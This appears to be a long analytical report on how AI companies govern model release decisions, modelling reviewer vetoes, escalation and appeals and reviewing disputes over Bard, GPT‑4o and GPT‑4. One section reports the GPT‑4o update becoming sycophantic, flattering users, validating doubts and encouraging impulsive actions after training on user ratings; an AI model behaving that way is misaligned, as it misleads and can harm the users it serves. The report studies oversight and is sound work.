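| Hold until a named test is done | 0.06 | 0.31 |

At the lower stakes, letting a third reviewer settle a split more than halves the losses from mistakes compared with either simple rule. At the higher stakes, it is worse than requiring both original approvals. If the third reviewer approves a disputed model, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 8.6% to 2.0%, which is still above the 1% threshold. The company should therefore hold the model whatever the third reviewer decides, and has little reason to request the review. In this example, the third reviewer's vote should decide a split only if H is between about 1.3 and 48 times D.

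These results are sensitive to the starting probability that a model is unsafe. At the lower stakes, releasing a disputed model is the better choice only if fewer than about 5.9% of models are unsafe, and no company could distinguish that from 5% with any confidence. The result for the higher stakes is less sensitive, since holding remains the better choice unless fewer than about 0.6% of models are unsafe.

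Companies will also struggle to estimate H, which is the average harm from releasing an unsafe model, not the worst-case harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If only one unsafe release in a hundred caused a $200 billion loss and the others did no harm, H would be $2 billion. On a split, the company should then release the model only if holding it would cost more than about $187 million. Delaying a major product could cost that much, but delaying a minor update probably wouldn't.

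The company can use the same arithmetic to choose the default outcome while a split is unresolved. The loss from a short wait is only part of D. But if the company plans to publish the model's weights, all of H is at stake from the first day, because it can't take the weights back. Suppose H is 9 times D and the loss from waiting a few weeks is a tenth of D. The harm is then 90 times the loss from waiting, so the company should wait, even though it would have released the model if the only alternative had been to hold it for good. With hosted access, a company that watches closely and can withdraw the model quickly may expose people to only part of H during those weeks. This weakens the argument for waiting, but only to the extent that the company would notice the harm in time.

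### Why one approval is a risky rule

Few companies would openly adopt a rule that any one approval is enough, but a company can end up with one, for example by letting a sponsor take a refused model to other reviewers until one approves it. With five independent reviewers who each have the example's 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

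Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to act, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

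In their model, each estimate is the true value plus an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should act, but one person working alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, so a company can't solve the problem just by hiring conscientious reviewers.

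Reviewers could compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they approve. A reviewer's approval changes the outcome only when everyone else has objected, so each should ask how safe the model is likely to be in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under one set of assumptions, two people should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at above 1, rather than above zero. They doubt that this is usually feasible, because people can do only limited calculations and can seldom express the value of a real action as a single number.

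If any one person can veto an action, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group blocks too many good actions. With two reviewers, 19% of safe models attract at least one objection, and with five reviewers, 41% do. As a company gives more people a veto, it will hold back more safe models, which is a good reason to give the veto to a few well-chosen reviewers.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence, taking a majority vote and giving one person the decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as their example of letting the tallest member decide, removes the group's tilt towards action and does fairly well on average, but it offers no protection if that member is biased. Letting the chair decide has the same weakness. A majority vote is less vulnerable to one person's bias, and in their five-person model it comes close to the best possible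 result.

Some critics think the unilateralist's curse does more good than harm. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support more conformity. Important progress has often come from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse offset some of that pressure.

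The historical objection is weak for AI releases. It is most persuasive where institutions suppress new ideas, but an AI company usually wants to launch its product, so the lone dissenter is more often the reviewer who objects.

### Do vetoes make reviewers approve too readily?

The case for requiring both approvals assumes that each reviewer votes according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged a similar assumption about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants, although many people believe it protects them.

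They argue that if a conviction needs every juror's vote, one juror's choice affects the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, in that situation, the others must have seen strong evidence, and so vote to convict despite the doubts. But if the others reason the same way, their votes reveal less than this juror supposes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) summarises the finding that, under a unanimity rule, jurors in the model never all vote purely on their own evidence, and that the rule leads to more convictions of innocent people.

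The same reasoning can apply to a release. Suppose a reviewer in the two-person example sees a warning sign, and H is 9 times D. The reviewer's objection matters only if the other reviewer approves. In that case, the chance that the model is unsafe is 8.6%, below the 10% threshold, so the reviewer should approve despite the warning sign. If both reviewers reason this way, there is an equilibrium (neither can do better by changing strategy alone) in which each approves about 5% of the time after seeing a warning sign. Wrongful releases rise from 4% to 5.7%. In another equilibrium, one reviewer approves everything and the other votes on the evidence, so only one reviewer's judgment affects the decision even though both sign.

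If H is 99 times D, a reviewer should object when the chance that the model is unsafe is above 1%. When one reviewer sees a warning sign and all the others approve, that chance is 8.6% with two reviewers, 2.0% with three and 0.46% with four. The doubtful reviewer should object in a group of two or three, but has a reason to go along with the others in a group of four. High stakes therefore favour a short list of required approvals, since people on a long list can more easily assume that someone else would have noticed a problem.

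Laboratory evidence suggests that some people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave groups of three or six people a task similar to a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but was less accurate about the groups' decisions.

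Jurors in the basic model vote without talking to each other, so they can only guess what the others have seen. A named reviewer who gives reasons, by contrast, can explain the warning sign and ask the other reviewer about it. The jurors' verdict is also final, whereas a company can investigate an objection and resubmit the AI model.

In a 1997 working paper, Coughlan extended the jury model by letting jurors communicate or by allowing a mistrial when they fail to agree. He identified general conditions under which jurors would vote honestly in either case. When they did, unanimity led to fewer errors than any other voting rule.

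Experiments also suggest that discussion makes the voting rule less important. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. The rules led to significantly different results when participants couldn't talk, but discussion shrank the differences and improved the groups' decisions under every rule.

In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Under a unanimity rule, a reviewer who can block a release alone may see little need to explain why. A company should therefore require written reasons for every objection and every approval.

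With that requirement, the jury model gives little reason to avoid requiring two named reviewers to both approve a release. That model better fits a launch form that a dozen managers sign without comment. A named reviewer might still approve an AI model they doubt because they fear for their job, but the jury model does not address that problem.

A company with a larger panel could also let reviewers vote no without vetoing a release. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) studies majority rules with veto power, under which a proposal passes if it wins a majority and nobody vetoes it. The paper finds that, compared with commonly used unanimity rules, these rules make some people better off and nobody worse off. Under such a rule, a reviewer could vote no over moderate doubts and save the veto for serious ones.

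### Splits that a test can and cannot settle

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same goals and that people disagree only because they have different information. Many splits over an AI model are like this. One reviewer might think its safeguards would stop a determined attacker, while the other thinks they wouldn't. They disagree about p, and they can test the safeguards by asking someone to attack them.

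Other reviewers agree on the risk but not on how much of it to accept. Two reviewers might both put the chance that a model is unsafe at 8.6%, but one wants to go ahead because they think an unsafe release would be 9 times as bad as a delay, while the other wants to wait because they think it would be 99 times as bad. Testing the model can't show which ratio is right.

A decisive test can still end the reviewers' split over this model, even if they continue to disagree about acceptable risk. If the model passes the test described earlier, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 8.6% to about 0.5%, and both would release it. If it fails, the chance rises to 64%, and both would hold it. Passing a weaker test might lower the chance only to 4%, and they would remain split.

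The reviewers should therefore agree before the test on what each result would mean. When H is 99 times D, a pass justifies release only if a safe model is more than nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. The test in the example meets this standard, since a safe model is 19 times as likely to pass. The third reviewer's approval does not, because a safe model is only 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to receive it.

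The reviewers should also agree on how much testing to do. In experiments by Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, reported in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, people gathered too much information when they had to fix the amount in advance. When they could gather it step by step, they did not apply a consistent standard over time. If the standard is loose, a sponsor could repeat a test until the model passed, or a reviewer could ask for another test after every pass. Naming a specific test, with a pass mark and a deadline, limits both tactics.

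The company can tell which kind of split it has by asking the objector what result would change their mind. If they name a particular result, the disagreement is probably factual, and the company can look for that result. If no feasible result would persuade them, they may be objecting to the level of risk itself. Some factual disagreements also can't be settled by any practical test, and Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion. When a factual disagreement remains unresolved, the company has to fall back on the threshold and its best estimate of p.

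Expertise in testing models does not make a person especially qualified to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem about who should vote on a risky action. In their example, two of the three people able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect are against it. They suggest it might be fairer to count everyone affected, though they leave the question open. An AI company bears much of the loss from a delay, while people outside it may bear most of the harm from an unsafe release. Its leaders therefore have a reason to underestimate H relative to D, even if they judge p perfectly.

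A company can reduce this problem by consulting people outside the company and setting an acceptable probability for each type of harm before it has a particular model to launch. The reviewers would then only have to agree on whether the model exceeds those limits.

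## When does escalation turn two-party review into one person's decision?

Escalation turns a two-party review into one person's decision when the sponsor always approves and an arbiter can overrule the safety reviewer. The reviewer's objection then stops a release only if the arbiter agrees with it. The earlier error table, in which letting a third reviewer settle splits looked like a reasonable compromise, assumed that both original parties judged the evidence. A sponsor who wants to launch the model may approve it without doing so.

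### The argument, premise by premise

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the others follow from them.

1. If the sponsor and the safety reviewer agree, the company does what they both recommend.
2. If they split, an arbiter decides, and nobody can appeal.
3. The company therefore releases a model exactly when at least two of the three people favour release.
4. The sponsor approves every model it proposes.
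5. The company therefore releases a model whenever the safety reviewer or the arbiter approves it.
6. An objection from the safety reviewer therefore holds a model only if the arbiter agrees.

Step 3 means that escalation gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If the sponsor and the reviewer agree, they already form a majority, and if they split, the arbiter's vote creates one. The only difference is workload, since the arbiter, unlike a committee member in Sah and Stiglitz's model, looks only at splits.

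By step 5, the sponsor has supplied one of the two votes needed before anyone has looked at the evidence. Either of the other two people can supply the second.

The reviewer can let a model through, because the arbiter never sees models the reviewer approves, but cannot stop one. Release is therefore one person's decision only when the reviewer objects, which is when a second opinion matters most.

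Step 4 is the premise most open to doubt. The sponsor has already approved every model that reaches review, so its vote cannot help separate safe models from unsafe ones. This is true even if the models under review are safer on average because a careful sponsor abandoned some unsafe ones before proposing them. Step 4 fails only if the sponsor keeps looking for faults during the review and sometimes changes its mind.

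### What escalation does to the error rates

Suppose, as before, that the safety reviewer and the arbiter each pass 20% of unsafe models and object to 10% of safe ones, independently of each other. The sponsor now approves everything.

If the reviewer's objection is binding, the company makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. It releases 20% of unsafe models and holds back 10% of safe ones.

If the sponsor can escalate an objection, either the reviewer or the arbiter can release the model by approving it. As calculated earlier, this rule results in 36% of unsafe models being released and 1% of safe ones being held.

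With a one-way override, by contrast, the arbiter can only stop releases, so a model needs approval from both the reviewer and the arbiter. American research-ethics rules for studies on people work in a similar way. The rate of wrongful releases is therefore 4% and the rate of wrongful holds is 19%, as calculated earlier for two required approvals.

The table also gives average counts for 1,000 models, of which 50 are unsafe.

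| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful hold | Unsafe models released (of 50) | Safe models held (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's objection is binding | 20% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Sponsor can escalate an objection | 36% | 1% | 18 | 9.5 |
| One-way override | 4% | 19% | 2 | 180.5 |

Escalation stops fewer unsafe models than the arbiter would stop alone. If the arbiter judged every model without a safety reviewer, the company would release 20% of unsafe models. With both people, it releases 36%, because a model needs approval from only one of them.

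A sponsor who sometimes objects would reduce this figure. If the sponsor passes a share *s* of unsafe models, independently of the other two, the wrongful release rate under escalation is 4% + 32% × *s*. A sponsor as careful as the reviewers (*s* = 20%) lowers it to 10.4%. At *s* = 50% it is 20%, the same as if the safety reviewer decided alone.

### If the arbiter is not independent

The arbiter may have helped to plan the launch or may have heard the case mainly from the sponsor. Let *r* be the probability that the arbiter overrules a correct objection. The company then releases the 20% of unsafe models that the reviewer missed, plus a share *r* of the 80% that the reviewer caught:

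wrongful release = 0.2 + 0.8*r*.

An independent arbiter in the example has an *r* of 0.2, which gives the 36% above. If *r* is 0.5, the company releases 60% of unsafe models, and if *r* is 1, it releases all of them. *r* will be lower if the arbiter tends to notice the same dangers as the reviewer, and higher if the arbiter relies on the sponsor's account.

*r* is a probability and can't be negative, so the result can't fall below 20%. If only objections can be appealed, appeals can add wrongful releases but can't prevent any. Even a perfect arbiter would leave the figure at 20%, because the arbiter never sees the unsafe models that the reviewer approved.

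It doesn't follow that these appeals are a bad bargain, since they also free safe models. Let *c* be the probability that the arbiter overrules a mistaken objection. Of 1,000 models, the reviewer objects to 40 unsafe ones and 95 safe ones. Escalation then releases 40*r* more unsafe models and 95*c* more safe ones. If an unsafe release does harm H and holding back a safe model costs D, escalation is worthwhile when 40*r* × H is less than 95*c* × D, or

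H / D < 2.4 × *c* / *r*, approximately.

With the independent arbiter, *c* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.2, which gives the same limit as before, about 10.7.

The formula also gives the accuracy an arbiter needs. Suppose the arbiter approves 90% of the safe models that the reviewer wrongly blocked. If H is 9 times D, the arbiter can overrule up to about 24% of correct objections before escalation does more harm than good. If H is 99 times D, the limit is about 2%. Few people could stay within the 2% limit when judging evidence that a specialist had already found worrying. At such high stakes, the company should make the objection binding unless it has strong evidence that its arbiter can meet that limit.

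### The case for appeals

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives an economic explanation of why courts allow appeals. He argues that the losing party often knows something about whether the decision was wrong. If the losers decide when to appeal, the higher court can concentrate on probable mistakes instead of rehearing every case. A sponsor could have similar knowledge. For instance, its engineers may know that the reviewer's worrying result came from a broken test.

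Escalation works best if losers appeal only mistaken decisions. According to a note in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996), this requires an appeal to cost more than it is worth to someone who lost correctly, but less than it is worth to someone who lost by mistake. If appeals cost too little, every loser will bring one, though a suitable fee can limit appeals to those who lost by mistake.

Suppose a launch is worth $10 million to the sponsor. An appeal against a mistaken objection succeeds 90% of the time, so it is worth $9 million, while an appeal against a correct objection succeeds 20% of the time and is worth $2 million. If escalating costs the sponsor $5 million, perhaps through a compulsory delay, it will appeal only when it believes the objection is mistaken. If the sponsor always judges this correctly, escalation reduces wrongful holds of safe models to 1% and leaves wrongful releases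 of unsafe models at 20%.

But most escalations probably require little more from the sponsor than a meeting. A sponsor may also be sincerely too optimistic about its model and believe every objection is mistaken, in which case no fee will separate good appeals from bad ones. Shavell (2010) acknowledges the related problem that the person appealing may not gain from the outcome in the way society would.

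Edward Schwartz, whose comment prompted the 1996 reply, criticised the assumption that appeal judges ignore what a party's decision to appeal reveals about the case. If only victims of mistakes appeal, a judge could infer that every appeal is justified and reverse every decision. Losers would then appeal whether or not they had a good case. Shavell replied that appeal judges don't reason this way in practice, and that colleagues who teach civil procedure agreed it would look improper. An arbiter at an AI company would likewise have to study each objection without assuming that a confident sponsor must have a point.

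The possibility of appeal may also change how carefully the reviewer works. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models a trial judge who can reduce mistakes by making more effort. A judge who fears embarrassment at being reversed has a reason to work harder, but one who cares mainly about the final verdict may make less effort because the appeal court can correct mistakes. The possibility of appeal could therefore increase or reduce errors overall.

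Both motives could make a safety reviewer less useful. A reviewer who relaxes because they expect the arbiter to catch their mistakes is wrong about mistaken approvals, which the arbiter never sees. A reviewer who fears reversal can avoid it by approving, because the sponsor won't appeal an approval. Even if the reviewer became more careful, that might not be enough. With *r* at 0.2, the reviewer would have to catch every unsafe model to bring wrongful releases back down to 20%.

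Chopard and colleagues also consider one-sided appeals. In the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal, but the rule against double jeopardy prevents prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. The second chance goes to the side that would suffer if an innocent person were convicted, which many people consider the worse mistake. A company that lets only sponsors appeal gives the second chance to the side that suffers from a wrongful hold. If wrongful releases are worse, the company should give approvals a second review instead, as it would with a one-way override.

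### Deciding without a review

A company can reach the same result without overruling anyone. If the arbiter may decide before the reviewers have answered, as OpenAI allows its chief executive to do, the arbiter can avoid an objection by deciding first. There may be innocent reasons to do this, such as an emergency in which the reviewers can't meet. But if the arbiter decides early whenever an objection seems likely, the company releases the same models as it would by overruling the reviewers, with no objection on record.

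Someone may also rule that a model doesn't need a review, for example because it is only a minor update. If that happens to a share *x* of unsafe models, the company releases all of those and 20% of the rest, or 0.2 + 0.8*x* of all unsafe models. This is the earlier formula with *x* in place of *r*, so exempting one unsafe model in five from review releases as many unsafe models as overruling one correct objection in five.

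The wording of an exemption can matter as much as the approval rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision "partly based" on marginal risk. That would cover more cases than version 3.4, which requires their approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

### Reviewers who expect to lose

A reviewer may also stop objecting. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer a way to think about this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about possible projects. If the superior learns enough, the superior's preference prevails. Otherwise the superior "rubber-stamps" whatever the subordinate proposes.

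The subordinate gets the full benefit of their effort only when the superior is uninformed. If E is the probability that the superior is informed and *b* is what the subordinate gains by getting their way, the subordinate keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × *b*. Raising E from 0 to 0.5 halves that reward, and if the burden of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the subordinate will do half as much work.

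The subordinate in this model proposes projects, which makes them more like a sponsor than a safety reviewer, but a reviewer faces the same incentive. A reviewer who expects the arbiter's own opinion to decide the outcome has less reason to spend weeks on a difficult test. Aghion and Tirole also find that when the superior's and subordinate's goals differ widely, a subordinate without formal authority does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate. Similarly, a reviewer might keep quiet about an early doubt if they expected the arbiter to use the warning to prepare a case for release.

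Even a fair arbiter could discourage a reviewer. In the example, the independent arbiter overrules 8 of the 40 correct objections and 85.5 of the 95 mistaken ones, or 69% of all objections. The arbiter is no more accurate than the reviewer and has no bias towards release. Most objections fail because most models are safe, but a reviewer who is overruled this often could easily conclude that objecting is pointless.

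Suppose the reviewer responds by objecting to only half of the unsafe models they notice. Of 50 unsafe models, the reviewer misses 10, says nothing about 20 and objects to 20, of which the arbiter releases 4. The company releases 34 unsafe models, or 68%, compared with 18 when the reviewer objected every time, but it records half as many overrides. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by how often superiors overrule people must correct for this kind of self-censorship.

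### When the arbiter follows the reviewer

The same theory also covers the opposite case, in which an arbiter knows much less than the reviewer, broadly shares the reviewer's goals, and so usually accepts the reviewer's recommendation. For example, a chief executive with no training in biology may have little basis for rejecting a specialist's warning about biological weapons. Then *r* and *c* are both close to zero, and the error rates return to those of a binding objection. The reviewer has real authority, even though the written rules make them an adviser.

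Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that make a superior more likely to defer, including having too many decisions and too little time for each. But an overworked arbiter could defer to the sponsor, who makes the proposal, rather than to the reviewer. In the basic model, an uninformed superior would rather accept a proposal than do nothing.

Urgency strengthens the sponsor's position in particular. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with a deadline, the superior can investigate only by delaying the product, which loses its value when a better one arrives. The less time there is before that happens, the sooner the superior stops checking and approves. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. An arbiter who first hears of a dispute just before a launch is in much the same position.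 A sponsor with a weak case may therefore want to submit it late, although an alert arbiter could treat the lateness as a warning sign.

The arbiter can guard against this. Aghion and Tirole note that if some of the possible projects would do harm, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. An arbiter who can't judge a model could likewise hold its release until the sponsor produces evidence that the safety reviewer can check.

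A superior's past deference on routine releases is also a poor guide to what they will do on a major one. A superior who wants subordinates to show initiative may build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A safety reviewer could win every argument about minor updates for two years and then lose the first dispute that affects the company's most valuable product.

All of this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole admit that systematic evidence about real authority is hard to find. They suggest using questionnaires, checking whom decisions benefit and finding out whose favour others in the organisation seek. An outsider who has only a company's written policy can't do any of this, so they can't assume that an adviser has more influence than the policy gives them.

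### Is a single final decider worth having anyway?

The strongest argument for giving one person the final say is that this person is clearly accountable, can weigh all the downsides, and can keep the company from deadlocking.

A company can hold one person responsible for its releases without letting that person override a safety reviewer. When two people must approve a release, each can blame the other if it goes wrong, whereas with a single decider the board, the courts and the public know who was responsible. The chief executive can provide the same clarity by answering for every model the company releases, even if a reviewer could have stopped it. The reviewer would then have to answer for the holds, which is harder to arrange because a reviewer with a veto may lose nothing from a delay.

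Accountability also works mainly after a decision is made. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who would lose a lot by reversing a subordinate's decision. The superior reverses it only if letting it stand would be worse, so smaller mistakes remain. A board that can reverse a launch is in a similar position. The person with formal authority isn't always the one who made the choice. A chief executive who signs dozens of approvals without studying them may be accountable on paper for decisions that the sponsor effectively made.

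The argument about resources is stronger. A safety reviewer sees one kind of risk, while a chief executive also sees what users would gain from the model and what resources its safeguards need. Constantin reported, for instance, that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. A reviewer who asks for such monitoring doesn't have to find the computing power to run it. Under OpenAI's framework, whoever makes the deployment decision also allocates the resources for safeguards, and so can weigh a safeguard against the resources it needs.

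But the person who sees all the losses doesn't bear all of them. Suppose H is 99 times D. Counting everyone's losses, a model should be released only if its chance of being unsafe is below 1%. But if the company would suffer the whole loss from a delay and only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release, its own ratio is 9.9. A chief executive who cares only about the company would then release any model with less than about a 9.2% chance of being unsafe. In the example, that includes a model that the reviewer objects to and the independent arbiter approves, which has an 8.6% chance.

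OpenAI's rules address deadlock by denying its Safety Advisory Group the power to "filibuster". A stubborn or mistaken reviewer could otherwise hold back a safe model indefinitely. For a model that hasn't launched, though, deadlock means that it stays unreleased, which a company should prefer when the evidence is doubtful and the stakes are high. A deadline for a named test can keep the wait short. Deadlock is more dangerous when the disputed release would itself reduce a risk, for example by fixing a serious fault in a model that people already use. The company can sometimes withdraw the faulty version while the argument continues, but if customers depend on it, someone may need the authority to release the fix.

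Dividing authority can also improve the evidence. Aghion and Tirole suggest that superiors with conflicting interests may each have more reason to study the matter and less reason to rely on the others' recommendations. They add that a subordinate may be able to play the superiors off against one another.

Letting one person decide is reasonable for routine updates to a hosted model, where the company can reverse a mistake and much of the potential harm comes from delay. It is hard to defend when a mistake would be severe and irreversible. The chief executive's advantages are mostly in judging the harm from delay, and in these cases a mistake would do more harm than delay.

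### How to check a written process

To see how much an objection counts under any written process, imagine that the sponsor wants to launch a model and the safety reviewer objects and won't reconsider. Then ask:

1. Who can still approve the release? If nobody can, the objection is binding. If the document doesn't settle this, as with Anthropic's joint decision by two people, check whether one of them can replace the other.
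2. Which of the reviewer's answers can the arbiter change? If the arbiter can change only objections, the process can only add wrongful releases. If the arbiter can change only approvals, it can only prevent them. If the arbiter examines every model and can change either answer, the reviewer is an adviser.
3. Can anyone avoid asking the reviewer? Look for emergency powers, exemptions for minor updates and clauses that let the arbiter act alone. Find out who decides whether they apply.
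4. Has the sponsor ever objected during a review? If not, leave its approval out when counting how many people judged the evidence.
5. What does it cost the sponsor to escalate? If it costs almost nothing, expect the sponsor to escalate every objection, including the correct ones.
6. When did an objection last stop a launch that the arbiter wanted? If the company can't name a case, a low number of overrides may only mean that the reviewer has stopped objecting.

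## What has happened when people disagreed over an AI release?

In the best-documented disputes over AI releases, the company went ahead despite its reviewers' doubts. Google launched the chatbot Bard in 2023 after two reviewers reportedly recommended blocking it. OpenAI launched an update to its GPT‑4o model in 2025 although some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off. Companies have also held models back, as OpenAI did with GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders don't know whether anyone inside the company wanted to release it.

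The quality of the evidence varies a lot. The account of the GPT‑4o decision comes from OpenAI itself, and a former executive and a former director have testified under oath about an earlier model. Most of the story about Bard comes from anonymous sources, and the director of the review team disputes it.

### Bard: a director changes the reviewers' assessment

In March 2023, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team, which was responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, assessed Bard shortly before its launch and recommended blocking the release. They thought Bard wasn't ready, even with its safeguards. The team's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Two people familiar with the process gave this account to the New York Times for *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (Communications Today).

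Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said that reviewers weren't supposed to give a view on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. According to her statement to Bloomberg, in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), she then escalated the edited analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google representative said that users had widely recognised the release as conservative, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023).

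Gennai accepts that she edited the assessment, and in her published replies she doesn't deny removing the recommendation. The two sides disagree about whether her edits made the risks look smaller. Google does not appear to have published either version of the document, so outsiders can't check this.

If the senior leaders saw only the edited version, they would have read a list of risks without learning that the people who had studied Bard wanted to stop it, so they could not have decided whether to overrule them. They may have heard about the objection in some other way, but neither report says so. Some of these leaders also ran the product and business sides of the company, so they had a stake in the launch.

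Gennai, who headed the review team, was herself under pressure to approve products faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met with senior research and safety executives. In a recording reviewed by the New York Times, Gennai recalled Walker telling them that AI releases were the company's priority and that they should "get in line". Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. In December, Gennai told her team that compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, although child safety still required 100%. This doesn't prove why she changed the Bard assessment, but it shows that she was hearing both from people who wanted faster releases and from people who wanted to maintain safety standards.

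No known rule let the reviewers block the launch. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary outside a few categories, such as biometrics and products for children. Informal protest didn't stop the launch either. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

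Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, later testified in an antitrust case that the company had not rushed it out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* rejects that claim. Reid's reported testimony was about the timing of the launch and doesn't establish what happened to the reviewers' assessment.

Microsoft had a similar dispute, though less is known about it. In several documents in 2022, ethics specialists and other employees warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in March it laid off the ethics team that had documented remaining concerns. Communications Today reported that Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, said hundreds of employees still worked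 on ethics. It isn't public who considered the warnings or whether anyone had the power to stop the launch.

### GPT‑4o: user ratings outweigh testers' doubts

OpenAI's account of the GPT‑4o update is unusually reliable evidence that doubts about a release were overruled, because the company was admitting its own mistake. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

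OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding. Internal experts talked to the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product.

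The automated tests mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. However, some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI considered holding back the update based only on the experts' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

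OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured success with the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether they are pleased. The experts judged the model differently and noticed something wrong, even if they could not name it.

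OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about a day. The company could undo the release because it hosted the model, but many people had already used it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

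OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided to launch, so the public doesn't know who made the decision or whether the experts argued against it. The company also didn't mention any involvement by its Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from experts' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. The experts' doubts now count for more, but OpenAI did not say who would decide whether to block a launch, so the experts may not have gained a veto.

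### GPT‑4 and GPT‑4 Turbo: releases that may have skipped review

A company can also avoid an objection by not asking the reviewers. Former OpenAI directors and executives have alleged that this happened with the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed new models.

Two of the allegations concern GPT‑4. They come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT‑4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT‑4 in India without the joint board's approval.

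In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an earlier and vaguer version of the second claim, saying that some staff believed Microsoft had added a new, inadequately tested version of GPT‑4 to Bing. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. More recent accounts treat the test in India as established. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023. There is no public sign that the joint board itself imposed any penalty.

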